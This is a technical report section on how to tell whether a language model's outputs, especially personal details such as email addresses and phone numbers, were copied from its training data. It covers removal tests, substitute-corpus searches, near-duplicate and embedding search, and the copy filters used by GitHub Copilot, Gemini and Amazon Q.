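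The removal test used greedy decoding. The researchers deleted every address that the model had revealed, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but others did. It took four rounds before the prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Retraining introduces some randomness, so the team also trained five models without deleting anything. In every trial, the models trained after a deletion output more new addresses than these controls. The newly exposed addresses had been close to extraction from the beginning, since the first model gave them higher probabilities than addresses that never appeared.

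Borkar and colleagues also found 177 addresses that a model did not reveal soon after training on them but did reveal after further training on other text. They deleted passages in the later text that contained names from those addresses, then repeated the further training. All but ten of the addresses stopped appearing.

Some of the 167 would probably have disappeared anyway. In a separate test on four addresses, the researchers replaced the later data with fresh data, and the model produced an address in only about 36% of trials on average. Changing the data without targeting names thus prevented extraction about 64% of the time, compared with 94% when they removed overlapping names. The comparison is rough because the replacement test was so small, but it suggests that overlapping names contribute to extraction.

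A lookup cannot detect this kind of influence. If the model produced Marwick's address because later training data contained other people named Ilse, the index would still point only to her own staff page. A developer who deletes one person's data and retrains should also repeat the extraction test for everyone else.

### From small models to large ones

Training costs keep these experiments small. The largest models have eight or nine billion parameters, and the largest corpus has 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. Bordt and Pawelczyk save money by running ten experiments in one training run, but this does not make the model larger. The ten experiments together change 1.8% of the data, and Bordt and Pawelczyk found negligible interference between them when they tested for it.

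The results are hard to extrapolate to larger models and corpora, because a larger model memorises a text after fewer copies, but a larger corpus dilutes those copies. A larger model may also reconstruct more from near-duplicates, so the share that survived the 20-token rule, 8% to 10%, could be higher for current systems.

Experiments with planted data isolate memorisation better than studies of natural web pages, but they cannot show what share of real matches comes from memorisation rather than guessing. A fictional person appears only in the planted biography, while a real person may also appear in event listings, old newsletters and other people's address books. A real person's address may also follow an obvious pattern, whereas Wei and colleagues generated addresses at random. Borkar and colleagues used real addresses but put them into unrelated Wikipedia articles, without the emails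 that would normally connect them to their owners.

### Match and cause

A removal test shows whether a string in the training data was necessary for an output, but a string can influence an output without being necessary. If two near-identical pages could each teach the model the same sentence, the model would still produce it after the developer deleted either one alone. In the table below, "caused" means that the output would disappear if the developer removed the string and retrained the model.

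| | Caused by training on that string | Not caused by training on that string |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Enron addresses that Borkar and colleagues extracted and then deleted, and that did not reappear | About 40% of the sequences in Liu and colleagues' original data, which retrained models completed without them |
| No match | Impossible if the index covers all the training data; possible if it omits a training stage | The 8% to 10% of sequences that models completed after the 20-token deletion; texts learned from damaged copies |

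Liu and colleagues' sequences appear in both rows because a search finds them in the original data but not in the filtered data. The study's percentages are not the odds that a matched email address was memorised, because the researchers selected sequences that a model had already completed, and many of these were boilerplate, which has far more near-duplicates than most people's contact details.

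A developer who finds a person's address in an index of the training data usually has to train another model to tell whether that text caused the original model to produce the address. Retraining is most realistic when the address occurs only in the post-training data, which is much smaller than the pretraining data. The developer could repeat that stage several times with the address and several times without it, then compare how often the resulting models produce it.

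## Models whose training data is undisclosed

Companies keep the training data of most commercial models secret, so outsiders cannot search the data for text that a model outputs or retrain the model without that text. In a December 2025 lawsuit, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, called training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Companies that let anyone download a model usually withhold its training data too. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* notes that its method cannot be used on most of these downloadable models because it requires the complete training data.

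Outsiders can instead search a substitute corpus, a large collection of public web text that probably overlaps with the training data. If ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example appears there, the address was public when someone collected that text. Developers take training data from much of the same public web, so the address may well have been in the training data too, but the search does not confirm this.

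If the address is not in the substitute corpus, the outsider learns nothing about the training data. The model may have invented the address, or the developer may have collected a staff page that the corpus lacks. The address could also have come from a source that was never public, such as a licensed database or another user's conversation.

### Checking ChatGPT's outputs against 9 terabytes of web text

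Researchers first did this check by hand, searching Google for text that a model had produced. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated it in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They combined four open corpora: the Pile (400 GB), RefinedWeb (1,080 GB), RedPajama (2,240 GB) and Dolma (5,600 GB). The suffix array for this text was 45 TB, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded them into memory one at a time. Building the array and running all the searches took three weeks on one machine with 176 processor cores.

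The researchers counted an output as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the corpus. To choose that length, they looked for accidental overlaps between the corpus and news articles written after it was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded repetitive strings, such as runs of blank space.

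A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so the team used a different procedure for personal data. They took 15,000 outputs from a 2023 version of ChatGPT and marked anything that looked like personal data, using pattern detectors for standard formats and a language model for names, birthdays and badly formatted addresses. They then looked up each marked string in the corpus. They found real personal data in 16.9% of all the outputs, and in 85.8% of those with at least one marked string.

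The researchers deliberately elicited training text from the model, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. Some of the matches may also be coincidences, since a common name or a date of birth can easily appear on an unrelated page.

To find out how much the corpus missed, the researchers split 494 outputs into 50-token sequences and searched Google for each sequence. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, compared with 70 in the corpus. Some of this gap exists because only the manual Google check counted nearly identical text as a match.

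Searching a larger corpus finds more matches. Nasr and colleagues would have found slightly under 20% of their matches with a random 200 GB sample of their text, and they estimated that doubling the full corpus might add another 20%. The choice of text also matters. RefinedWeb produced the fewest matches of the four corpora, although it is more than twice the size of the Pile, and nearly all the matches found in RedPajama were also in one of the others.

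### Ordinary prompts and human writing

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied what models copy from their training data when nobody is trying to extract it. They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 writing tasks, such as travel blogs, tutorials and film reviews, and gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. As a substitute for the undisclosed training data, they used 10 TB of web text from before March 2022.

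For each response, they calculated the share of characters that belonged to an exact match of at least 50 characters. If a match included words from the prompt, they subtracted the length of the longest stretch it shared with the prompt. A 60-character match that contained a 20-character phrase from the prompt therefore counted as 40 characters and fell below the threshold.

On average, 7% to 15% of a model's text overlapped with the corpus, with Gemini models at the low end and Claude 3 Opus at the top. The rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older models. Only about 2.5% of responses contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

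Many of the 50-character matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". To see how often people write such phrases, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. The median overlap for human writing was zero in all three categories. The average for film reviews was over 7%, largely because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped with the corpus by at least 80%, 122 were copies of older reviews.

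The gap between models and people suggests that memorisation contributes to the overlap, although models may also use more stock phrases. A second comparison avoids this problem by using only model outputs. The team asked models for news articles about events before and after their training data ended, and the overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. However, this test had only 20 prompts of each kind. The corpus is also more likely to include pages about the earlier events, so names and quotations in those articles have more chances to match.

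These results say little about personal data, because most email addresses and phone numbers are shorter than the 50-character threshold.

With a complete index, researchers can use a stricter measure. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* gave three open models everyday sentences and other natural sentences that were not in their training data. At most 0.03% of the outputs were at least 50 tokens long and occurred in full in the training data. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, the figure was between 0.14% and 0.52%. A short match can mean little. In the same study, 826 of 2,000 English sentences from a collection written by volunteers occurred word for word in Dolma 3, the training data of Olmo 3.

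### Comparisons with a single known text in 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested newer commercial models without a substitute corpus. They compared each output with one text that the model might have memorised. This method needs no index, but it can detect copying only from that text.

*StoryScope* (2026) compared AI-written stories with the human stories on which their prompts were based. It counted a pair if the two stories shared a run of at least 13 words or tokens beyond what mismatched human stories shared:

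| Model | Stories with a shared 13-gram | Stories with near-verbatim overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.43% | 0.07% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.57% | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66% | 0.14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.17% | 0.32% |

The stricter measure in the last column requires, among other things, a shared stretch of at least 30 tokens. The rates are much lower than those of Aerni and colleagues, but newer models do not necessarily copy less, because a story could repeat text from many other web pages without affecting the result. *StoryScope* treats the overlap as a sign of possible memorisation, not as proof that a model trained on a particular story.

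*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a research paper and asked them to write the rest. It then looked for runs of eight and 13 words shared between the GPT models' versions and the real paper, excluding any that were also in the abstract. Overlap with an unrelated paper served as the chance baseline. GPT-4o had slightly more overlap than the others, probably because it repeated parts of the abstract. The comparison did not exclude these passages because the original PDF had different line breaks and hyphenation.

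In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared outputs with the text of known books. They found that four commercial models from 2025 could still reproduce copyrighted text, in amounts that varied widely between models and books.

None of the three studies measured personal data. The same method would work for someone checking a model's outputs for their own phone number, but it would not find copied details about people nobody thought to check for.

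### How missing text lowers the measured rate

Suppose a model outputs 1,000 email addresses, 200 of which it copied from its training data. Ignoring chance matches, a developer with a complete index would find all 200 and report a rate of 20%. An outsider's substitute corpus contains only some of them. In Nasr and colleagues' manual check, the corpus found 70 of the 150 outputs that Google found, or 47%. With the same coverage here, the outsider would find 94 addresses and report a rate of 9.4%:

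measured rate = true rate × coverage = 20% × 47% = 9.4%

Someone without access to the training data could divide the measured rate of copying by the index's coverage of that data to recover the true rate, but would first have to know the coverage. A web search can provide an estimate, although it also misses deleted pages and private data.

Coverage can also distort comparisons between models. If a second model's true rate was also 20%, but the same corpus covered only 70% of the addresses it copied, its measured rate would be 14%. Nasr and colleagues found 13 times as many distinct 50-token matches for Mistral 7B as for Falcon 7B, a model of similar size. They judged the difference too large to come from coverage alone. Their corpus also included part of Falcon's training data, which should have favoured matches for Falcon.

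Coverage depends on how often a string is repeated. If a substitute corpus contains each training page with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, it has a 30% chance of containing an address that is on one page. For an address on ten pages, the chance is 97%:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Searching a substitute corpus is more likely to find the repeated addresses that models are most likely to memorise than an address that appears on only one staff page.

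An estimate of coverage for long passages may not apply to personal details, because a short string such as a phone number can match any page that contains it, while a 50-token sequence needs a page with the same surrounding text. Dividing the 16.9% of ChatGPT outputs with real personal data by 47% would give 36%. But only about 19.7% of the outputs (16.9% divided by 0.858) contained anything that the researchers had marked as possible personal data, so the 36% figure could be correct only if their detectors had missed nearly half of the affected outputs.

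### What developers can search and what they must disclose

A model's developer can avoid gaps in coverage because it has the training files, including licensed text, post-training data and web pages that have since gone offline. It may also be able to check the conversation log to see whether an address came from a web search or an uploaded document.

Indexing the files takes a lot of computing but is feasible for a company that can train a large model. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, researchers at the University of Southern Denmark indexed the roughly 6 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 in 60,000 to 70,000 processor-core hours, or about three weeks on a 128-core machine. The index took up 52 TB, compared with about 42 TB at seven bytes per token, probably because they used Llama 2's tokeniser, which tends to divide text into more tokens.

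The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they include a list of the large public datasets used, the names of the developer's web crawlers, the collection period and a description of the scraped content. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content used for training* that developers must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped.

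An outsider could use this information to build a better substitute corpus, for example by downloading the listed public datasets and adding archived pages from the listed domains for the right period. The corpus would still be incomplete. A domain name does not show which pages the developer kept after filtering, and the website of a small organisation such as the Harrowgate Botanical Trust would probably not be in the top 10%. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the template also covers private datasets and user interactions. These sources may contain personal details that were never on the web, but a description of them does not make them searchable.

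California's law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 and requires less detail. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets, but the law does not define that term, according to Conventus Law. The summary must cover at least twelve listed topics, according to a federal court quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI has sued to block the law. In March 2026, the court refused to suspend it while the case continues, without deciding whether it is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) explains. xAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

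Even if the law survives, the summaries it requires will not contain the text needed to build an index. According to Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*, developers must say whether their datasets include personal information. If a developer answers yes, Marwick still cannot tell whether the datasets include her address.

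## Near-copies and paraphrases that exact matching misses

Even when an index covers all the training data, an exact search can miss a copied detail. These misses have several causes, and each needs a different remedy:

| Cause | Training data | Output | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 020 7946 0143 | +44 (20) 7946-0143 | Convert both to one standard form | Unrelated numbers can become identical |
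| Token boundaries | An address after a bracket | The same address after a space | Search by character | Slower searches |
| Small edits | "has curated the alpine house" | "has run the alpine house" | Edit distance or MinHash | Heavy computation or storage |
| Translation | "She lives next to the school" | "Sie wohnt neben der Schule" | Translate first, or use multilingual embeddings | Extra searches or looser matches |
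| Restatement | "14 Rectory Lane" | "She lives two doors from the school" | Embedding search, then a careful reader | The answer may depend on several documents |

### Different formats and token boundaries

Format differences are the easiest to fix. A program can normalise a phone number by deleting spaces, dots, hyphens and brackets and replacing the country code +44 with 0. Every version of the London number in the table then becomes 02079460143. For an email address, the program changes capitals to lower case and turns "[at]" back into "@".

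The developer also has to normalise the stored strings in the same way as the output. This takes almost no extra work with a separate list or Bloom filter of personal data, because a program can normalise each string before storing it. A full-text index keeps the original formats, so the developer has to search for each likely version. The London number has two gaps, and if each can hold a space, a dot, a hyphen or nothing, there are 16 versions. Three possible prefixes (0, +44 and 0044) and optional brackets around the area code raise the total to 96. With OLMoTrace's index and disks, searching for all 96 would take just over a second, compared with 12 milliseconds for one.

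Normalising the whole corpus would avoid the extra searches but create false matches. If a parts list contained "020, 7946, 0143", deleting the punctuation would turn three part numbers into a phone number. Running a pattern detector first and normalising only what it finds is safer, although the detector then has to recognise unusual formats.

Token boundaries cause misses only in token indexes such as infini-gram. In these indexes, a developer can drop the first and last tokens from the query, which are the most likely to change with the surrounding text, and then check each result for the full string. When comparing passages, Prashanth and colleagues avoid a similar problem by counting edits in characters, so identical text has a distance of zero however the tokeniser divided it.

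### One changed token in a passage of 50

Suppose the training data contains a 50-token biography of Ilse Marwick, and a model reproduces it with only token 26 changed. The longest exact match is then 25 tokens, with 25 matching tokens before the change and 24 after it. This output would not count as memorised under the 50-token rule that Nasr and colleagues used, and a filter that blocked only 50-token matches would let it through.

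In general, k replaced tokens divide a passage of L tokens into at most k + 1 unchanged runs, so:

longest exact match ≥ (L − k) / (k + 1)

Four evenly spaced changes to a 50-token passage would split the remaining 46 correct tokens into five runs, the longest only ten tokens long. The Wikipedia test showed that prediction alone can produce some matches of that length, so an output that is 92% copied could look like weak evidence of copying.

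Edit distance measures similarity better because it counts changes wherever they fall. Cooper and colleagues use a distance of this kind to decide which near-duplicates count as members of the training data. A sequence is a member at tolerance ε if the data contains a sequence of the same length within distance ε of it. The biography with one changed token would be a member at a tolerance of one token edit.

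### How altered copies add to memorisation

Near-copies also occur within the training data, where they can strengthen a model's memory of a text without adding to the number of exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100 synthetic passages of 100 tokens each into a collection of books, either as exact copies or with some tokens replaced. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and measured how well a membership test could tell the passages from unseen ones. A single copy gave a score of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. One original and nine versions with four tokens replaced in each gave 0.87.

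The same researchers expanded the experiment in *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026). They trained models on different numbers of exact copies to find how many would have the same effect as a set of altered ones. Dividing that number by the number of altered copies gives the exact duplicate equivalent, ρ. If ρ is 0.6, ten altered copies strengthen memorisation about as much as six exact ones. These are the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

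| Change to a 100-token passage | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between each run of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between each run of 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| Ten tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| Ten tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Half the tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
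| Whole passage paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Results for replaced tokens were similar in three other models. Paraphrases had less effect, but the effect grew as they shared more of the original's wording. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on shared tokens, not shared meaning. Reworded biographies worked well in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but that tested recall of facts, not memory of a particular wording.

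The experiments used models with at most 2.7 billion parameters and added the passages after the main training run. The data always included at least one copy of the original passage, so ρ does not measure what a model would learn from altered copies alone.

To see how common near-copies are, the team searched SlimPajama, an open corpus of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each had about 4,000 further versions within an edit distance of 14, where 10 means changing a tenth of the tokens. At that distance, ρ was at least 0.6, so these versions could add as much memorisation as 2,400 or more exact copies, on top of the 1,000 or so that an index would count.

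Pages about one person don't typically contain such heavily repeated sequences. Many near-copies also come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. If a staff directory uses one template for everyone, each entry gives the model another example of the standard wording but a different phone number. So a developer estimating how often a model was trained on Marwick's number should count only the near-copies that contain it.

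Deduplication does not reliably remove near-copies. Developers often delete repeated strings of at least 50 tokens, but Shilov and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 near-copies per sequence would survive this at an edit distance of 20. Their 2024 study found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-copy with no more than four replaced tokens.

### Finding near-copies in a large corpus

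Calculating edit distance between two short passages is quick, but searching a whole corpus this way is not. A standard algorithm compares every token in the passage with every token in the corpus. For a 50-token passage and OLMo 2's training data, that is:

50 × 4.6 trillion = 230 trillion comparisons

One search would take about half an hour on 128 processor cores, each making a billion comparisons per second. Faster algorithms exist, but computing time remains a problem even for research. Shilov and colleagues scanned only 5% of SlimPajama for near-copies of their 100 sequences and extrapolated to the rest.

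An approach that takes less computation is to use exact search to find documents worth comparing. *Retracing the Past* (2025), a study of how to make models output training data, uses infini-gram to retrieve documents that contain pieces of each output. It then finds the longest string that the output shares with each document and extends the match in both directions, allowing up to five or ten mismatches in 50 tokens.

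This method works only if the exact search retrieves the source document. By the formula above, a 50-token copy with five replaced tokens must contain an unchanged run of at least eight tokens, which is often distinctive enough to search for. With ten replaced tokens, the longest run might be only four tokens, and four ordinary words can occur on millions of pages. Because the search retrieves only some of those pages, it could miss the source.

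MinHash, a method developers use to remove near-duplicate documents from training data, avoids the need for a long unchanged run. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Marwick's 50-token biography contains 46 5-grams. Replacing token 26 changes five of them, so the original and altered versions share 41 of 51 distinct 5-grams, giving a Jaccard similarity (J) of 0.80. With 13-grams, the same replacement changes 13 of 38, and J falls to 25/51, or 0.49. SlimPajama's deduplication rule used 13-grams and a threshold of 0.8, so it would treat these two texts as different.

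To avoid comparing every pair of texts in full, a program using MinHash hashes every n-gram in a text and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two texts have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity. If two texts have the same smallest result for 160 of 200 hash functions, their similarity is about 0.80. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) uses MinHash alongside a suffix array because small, scattered differences between documents make exact matching less effective.

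MinHash is less suited to finding a short copied passage in a long document. If the biography were on a 2,000-token page, even a perfect copy would share only 46 of the page's roughly 1,996 5-grams, so J would be about 0.02. The developer would need to store results for short, overlapping sections instead. For OLMo 2's training data, storing 200 four-byte results for each 50-token section, with a new section starting every 25 tokens, would take about 147 TB, more than four times the size of the data's suffix-array index.

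Peng, Wang and Deng (2023) developed a more efficient search for near-duplicate sequences to measure memorisation. Shilov and colleagues report that Peng et al. found that a notable share of the sequences generated by GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had near-duplicates in the models' training data.

These methods help with copied passages but not with isolated personal details. An eight-token email address has only four 5-grams, and changing either of the two middle tokens alters all of them. The Jaccard similarity then falls to zero, although seven of the eight tokens are the same.

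### Searching for similar words

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents how people use a word, so words with related meanings usually have similar embeddings. *SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to find phrases with the same structure but different words. For each word in a query, the program finds similar words in the corpus's vocabulary, then looks for places where any combination of these words appears in the same order as in the query.

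In the 3.4 billion words of English Wikipedia, an exact search for "homemade bombs" found 107 matches. SoftMatcha found 1,473, including "home-made grenades" and "homemade missiles". SoftMatcha searches took an average of 0.098 seconds, compared with 0.005 seconds for exact matching.

SoftMatcha becomes slow on much larger corpora, so *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) combines word embeddings with a suffix array. It builds possible matches one word at a time and discards any that do not occur in the corpus. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first finds words similar to "olympics", then tries adding words similar to "gold" to each one that occurs in the corpus. It also allows extra or missing words, with a smaller penalty for common ones such as "the".

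On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, half the searches took less than 0.09 seconds and 95% took less than 0.28 seconds. The index, including the text, took up 21.6 TB and took about 54 hours to build. Exact searches were faster than with infini-gram because the program needs only one disk read. Their 95th-percentile time was 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for infini-gram.

These times are for queries of up to ten tokens. A 458-token response contains 449 overlapping ten-token strings, so checking them one after another would take about 40 seconds at the median speed. Running searches in parallel would reduce the wait, but a developer would probably still use SoftMatcha 2 for audits rather than to check every output.

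The program also compares individual words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". For the same reason, it can miss a paraphrase that replaces one word with several.

### Searching for similar meaning

Embedding search can find looser paraphrases by representing a whole passage as one list of numbers. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, used it to compare outputs from SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, with all their pretraining data. They split the data into 512-token chunks and retrieved the 100 closest in meaning to each output. A second model then compared shorter sections of the output with those chunks.

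Even new human writing resembles something in a large corpus, so each score was divided by the typical score for human text outside the training data. A result above 1 means the output is closer to the training data than comparable human writing is.

The researchers conclude that the models draw on training data over much longer stretches than studies of n-grams had reported. Exact overlap tends to disappear as a passage gets longer, even if the passage restates the meaning of a training document throughout. Instruction-tuned models produced text less similar to the pretraining data than their base versions did, even when the researchers compared only correct answers. A change of style could look like new content in an n-gram comparison, but embeddings are less sensitive to style.

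Creating the embeddings took about 8,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, and the released chunks and indexes take up about 20 TB. Later searches take much less computing. Davydov and colleagues warn against using their scores to identify memorised content or establish where an output came from. A high score could simply mean that many people have explained the same fact.

Embedding search also works poorly for personal details hidden in ordinary sentences. Suppose a staff page gives Marwick's address as 14 Rectory Lane, and the assistant writes "she lives two doors from the school". A search for that sentence would probably return pages about living near schools. The assistant could have combined the staff page with another that gives the school's address as 18 Rectory Lane, but neither page states how close she lives to the school. To trace the sentence to its sources, a person or another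 language model would have to find both pages and combine them, and the assistant might still have guessed correctly without using either.

Email addresses and phone numbers usually stay the same in translation, so a developer can look them up as usual. For translated prose, the developer could translate the output into the main languages of the corpus and search for each version, or use embeddings that place sentences with similar meanings close together across languages. Deguchi and colleagues included a multilingual embedding model in their comparison, but they searched English and Japanese separately, so their results do not show how well it finds translations.

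### Why looser matching causes more false alarms

A small difference leaves the meaning of most text intact, but one different digit in a phone number usually means a different person or business. Word embeddings are bad at distinguishing numbers because numbers appear in similar contexts. In an example from Deguchi and colleagues, a search for "Theorem 1" also finds "Theorem 3".

The Pile's estimated 278,000 real North American phone numbers show how quickly false matches increase. In a ten-digit number, eight digits can each change to nine other values. The other two cannot be 0 or 1, so each has seven alternatives. That gives 86 valid numbers that differ from the original by one digit:

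(8 × 9) + (2 × 7) = 86

Counting the original, a search that allows one wrong digit therefore accepts 87 numbers for every real one. If the Pile's numbers do not repeat, a random valid number would match at these rates:

| Digits that may differ | Numbers accepted for each real one | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 1 | 87 | 1 in 260 |
| 2 | 3,412 | 1 in 7 |

If the search allowed one wrong digit, the number of chance matches among 100,000 invented phone numbers would rise from about four to about 380. The looser search would also find numbers that the model had copied with one wrong digit, but those would be less useful to someone trying to reach the number's owner.

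Email addresses are longer, so random matches are rarer, but real colleagues can have very similar addresses. Only one letter separates ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example from ilsa.marwick@harrowgate.example.

Whether a near match is a false alarm depends on the purpose of the search. Yoneda and colleagues used SoftMatcha 2 to look for test questions in a training corpus. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the looser search flagged another 36. They judged 29 of those 36 to be genuine overlap, a precision of 81%. In 11 of the 29, the training data contained the same question with different numbers, such as a sum of 139 instead of 25. These matches matter for a test because the model may have learned how to solve the problem. In a search for copied phone numbers, a match with different digits would be a false alarm, and counting those 11 as false alarms would lower precision to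 50%.

A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by matching the personal detail more strictly than the text around it. After normalisation, every digit of a phone number or character of an email address would have to match, but the surrounding passage could contain a few edits. If the model reproduced Marwick's exact number in a slightly altered copy of her biography, this search would find both the number and the biography. It would not report her number as copied if the model used the same biography template with another person's number.

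This approach does not work for a sentence about someone's illness. A looser search can find possible sources, but someone has to check whether they describe the same person and the same condition. Requiring the person's name to appear nearby would leave fewer documents to read but would miss pages that use only a nickname or "she".

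## Filters that block matching text in deployed products

Since June 2022, GitHub has offered a filter that blocks copied code in Copilot, its programming assistant. Google and Amazon run similar checks. All three companies built these checks mainly for copyright and software licences, so the checks detect long copied passages. GitHub and Google have separate checks for personal data.

### GitHub Copilot

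Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, answers questions in chat, and can carry out whole tasks as an agent. Its filter compares suggestions and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of every public repository on GitHub.com, according to GitHub's documentation. A GitHub FAQ gives the threshold for a match as 65 lexemes, which average 150 characters. A lexeme is the smallest meaningful unit of a program, such as a variable name, a bracket or a plus sign. The line `total = price + tax` has five lexemes, so a match would need about 13 lines like it. The filter removes spaces and tabs before comparing, according to *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, a guide Ryan Salva wrote as GitHub's vice president of product.

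A user or administrator chooses what Copilot does with a match. In Block mode, Copilot discards the suggestion and moves on to the next one in its queue. According to GitHub's guide to the settings, Block mode also covers near matches. In Allow mode, Copilot shows the suggestion. If the programmer accepts it, Copilot logs the addresses of the files that contain the same code and the name of the licence, if it finds one. At first, GitHub offered only blocking. In its *Preview* (2022), GitHub acknowledged that this did not suit every use and promised a list of similar code that programmers could sort by licence. GitHub (2023) then released a trial version of this feature, called code referencing. Programmers can often reuse open-source code legally by crediting its author, so showing them the source may be more useful than blocking the suggestion.

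GitHub reports that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. According to Salva, they are much more common when a programmer starts a new file and almost never occur when Copilot has existing code to work from. This suggests that many matches are the most predictable way to begin a common task. In an example from GitHub's FAQ, two strangers who each start a new file for quicksort probably receive the same suggestion. The 1% figure covers all suggestions, many of which are presumably short, so the rate among long suggestions could be higher.

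Copilot's index is a substitute for its models' training data, which also included ordinary prose and code published outside GitHub. The index leaves out private repositories and everything outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, and repositories deleted before a refresh may be missing, even if a model trained on them. Code referencing in the editor also ignores any suggestion the programmer has altered.

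GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the Copilot coding agent ignores the Block setting and highlights matching code in its session logs instead. A company that has chosen to block matches could therefore still receive copied code from the agent, and would have to read the logs to find out.

### Google's recitation checks

Other companies' software can use Google's Gemini models through an interface that returns a reason whenever a response ends, and one possible reason is RECITATION. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a post on Google's developer forum, Halas quotes the documentation as saying that generation stopped because the content "potentially contains copyright violations". In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, a reply to another user, Martin_Phee, explains that the output may resemble text from copyrighted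 sources in the model's training data. According to Firebase's *CitationMetadata interface*, a reference page for Google's app-building platform, a response can also carry a list of citations. None of these sources states how long a match must be to trigger a stop, or how often stops happen.

The forum posts describe false alarms. Halas was using Gemini to translate and edit text from their own website, and every citation pointed back to that site. Martin_Phee had processed about 24,000 documents from the US Food and Drug Administration's website before the errors became frequent. The check cited a patent application that was not among those documents. In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, a user reports that Gemini repeatedly cut off or withheld answers about files they had written and uploaded.

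These reports show what can happen when a filter treats text from the conversation like text from the training data, but not how common the problem is, because people post on such forums when something goes wrong. Aerni and colleagues reduced this problem in their measurements by subtracting wording that also appeared in the prompt, and a live filter could do the same. This would help little with translations, because the output and the prompt are in different languages.

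### Amazon's reference tracker

Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, logs suggestions that resemble public code. According to *Using code references*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the log in Visual Studio shows the licence, the source code, the matching fragment and where the programmer accepted the suggestion. The feature is on by default in most code editors, and in some of them an administrator can block suggestions that resemble public code. The version in Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs, always omits such suggestions. AWS includes both tracking and blocking in its free and paid plans.

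AWS's guide does not state how long a match must be or how often matches occur. It describes a reference as information about the source that Amazon Q "used to generate a recommendation". A text match cannot establish that Amazon Q used a particular source, especially when the same code appears in many repositories.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support* announces that support for the assistant's editor plugins will end on 30 April 2027, and directs users to Kiro, a newer product. Kiro's *Code references* says the feature is off by default. The setting is labelled "Allow Kiro to generate code with references", which suggests that Kiro withholds matching code while the setting is off, rather than showing it without a source.

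### What happens to personal data

Copilot's contract terms show that its filter is meant to address copyright claims. Salva writes in *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot* that GitHub will defend business customers against such claims over unmodified suggestions, but only if they have set the filter to Block.

A threshold of 150 characters is better suited to protecting copyright than privacy. It is almost five times the length of the email address ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example. The gap is wider when length is counted in lexemes, because programming tools usually treat quoted text as a single lexeme. If Copilot's filter does the same, Marwick's address in quotation marks counts as one of the 65 lexemes needed for a match. The filter could still block her address as part of a longer copied passage, such as a page of code with her contact details at the top.

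GitHub relies on a pattern detector to catch short details. Salva explains that Copilot cuts off responses containing unique identifiers, such as email addresses, IP addresses, GitHub links, and passwords or keys written into code. He does not mention phone numbers, which are harder to detect reliably.

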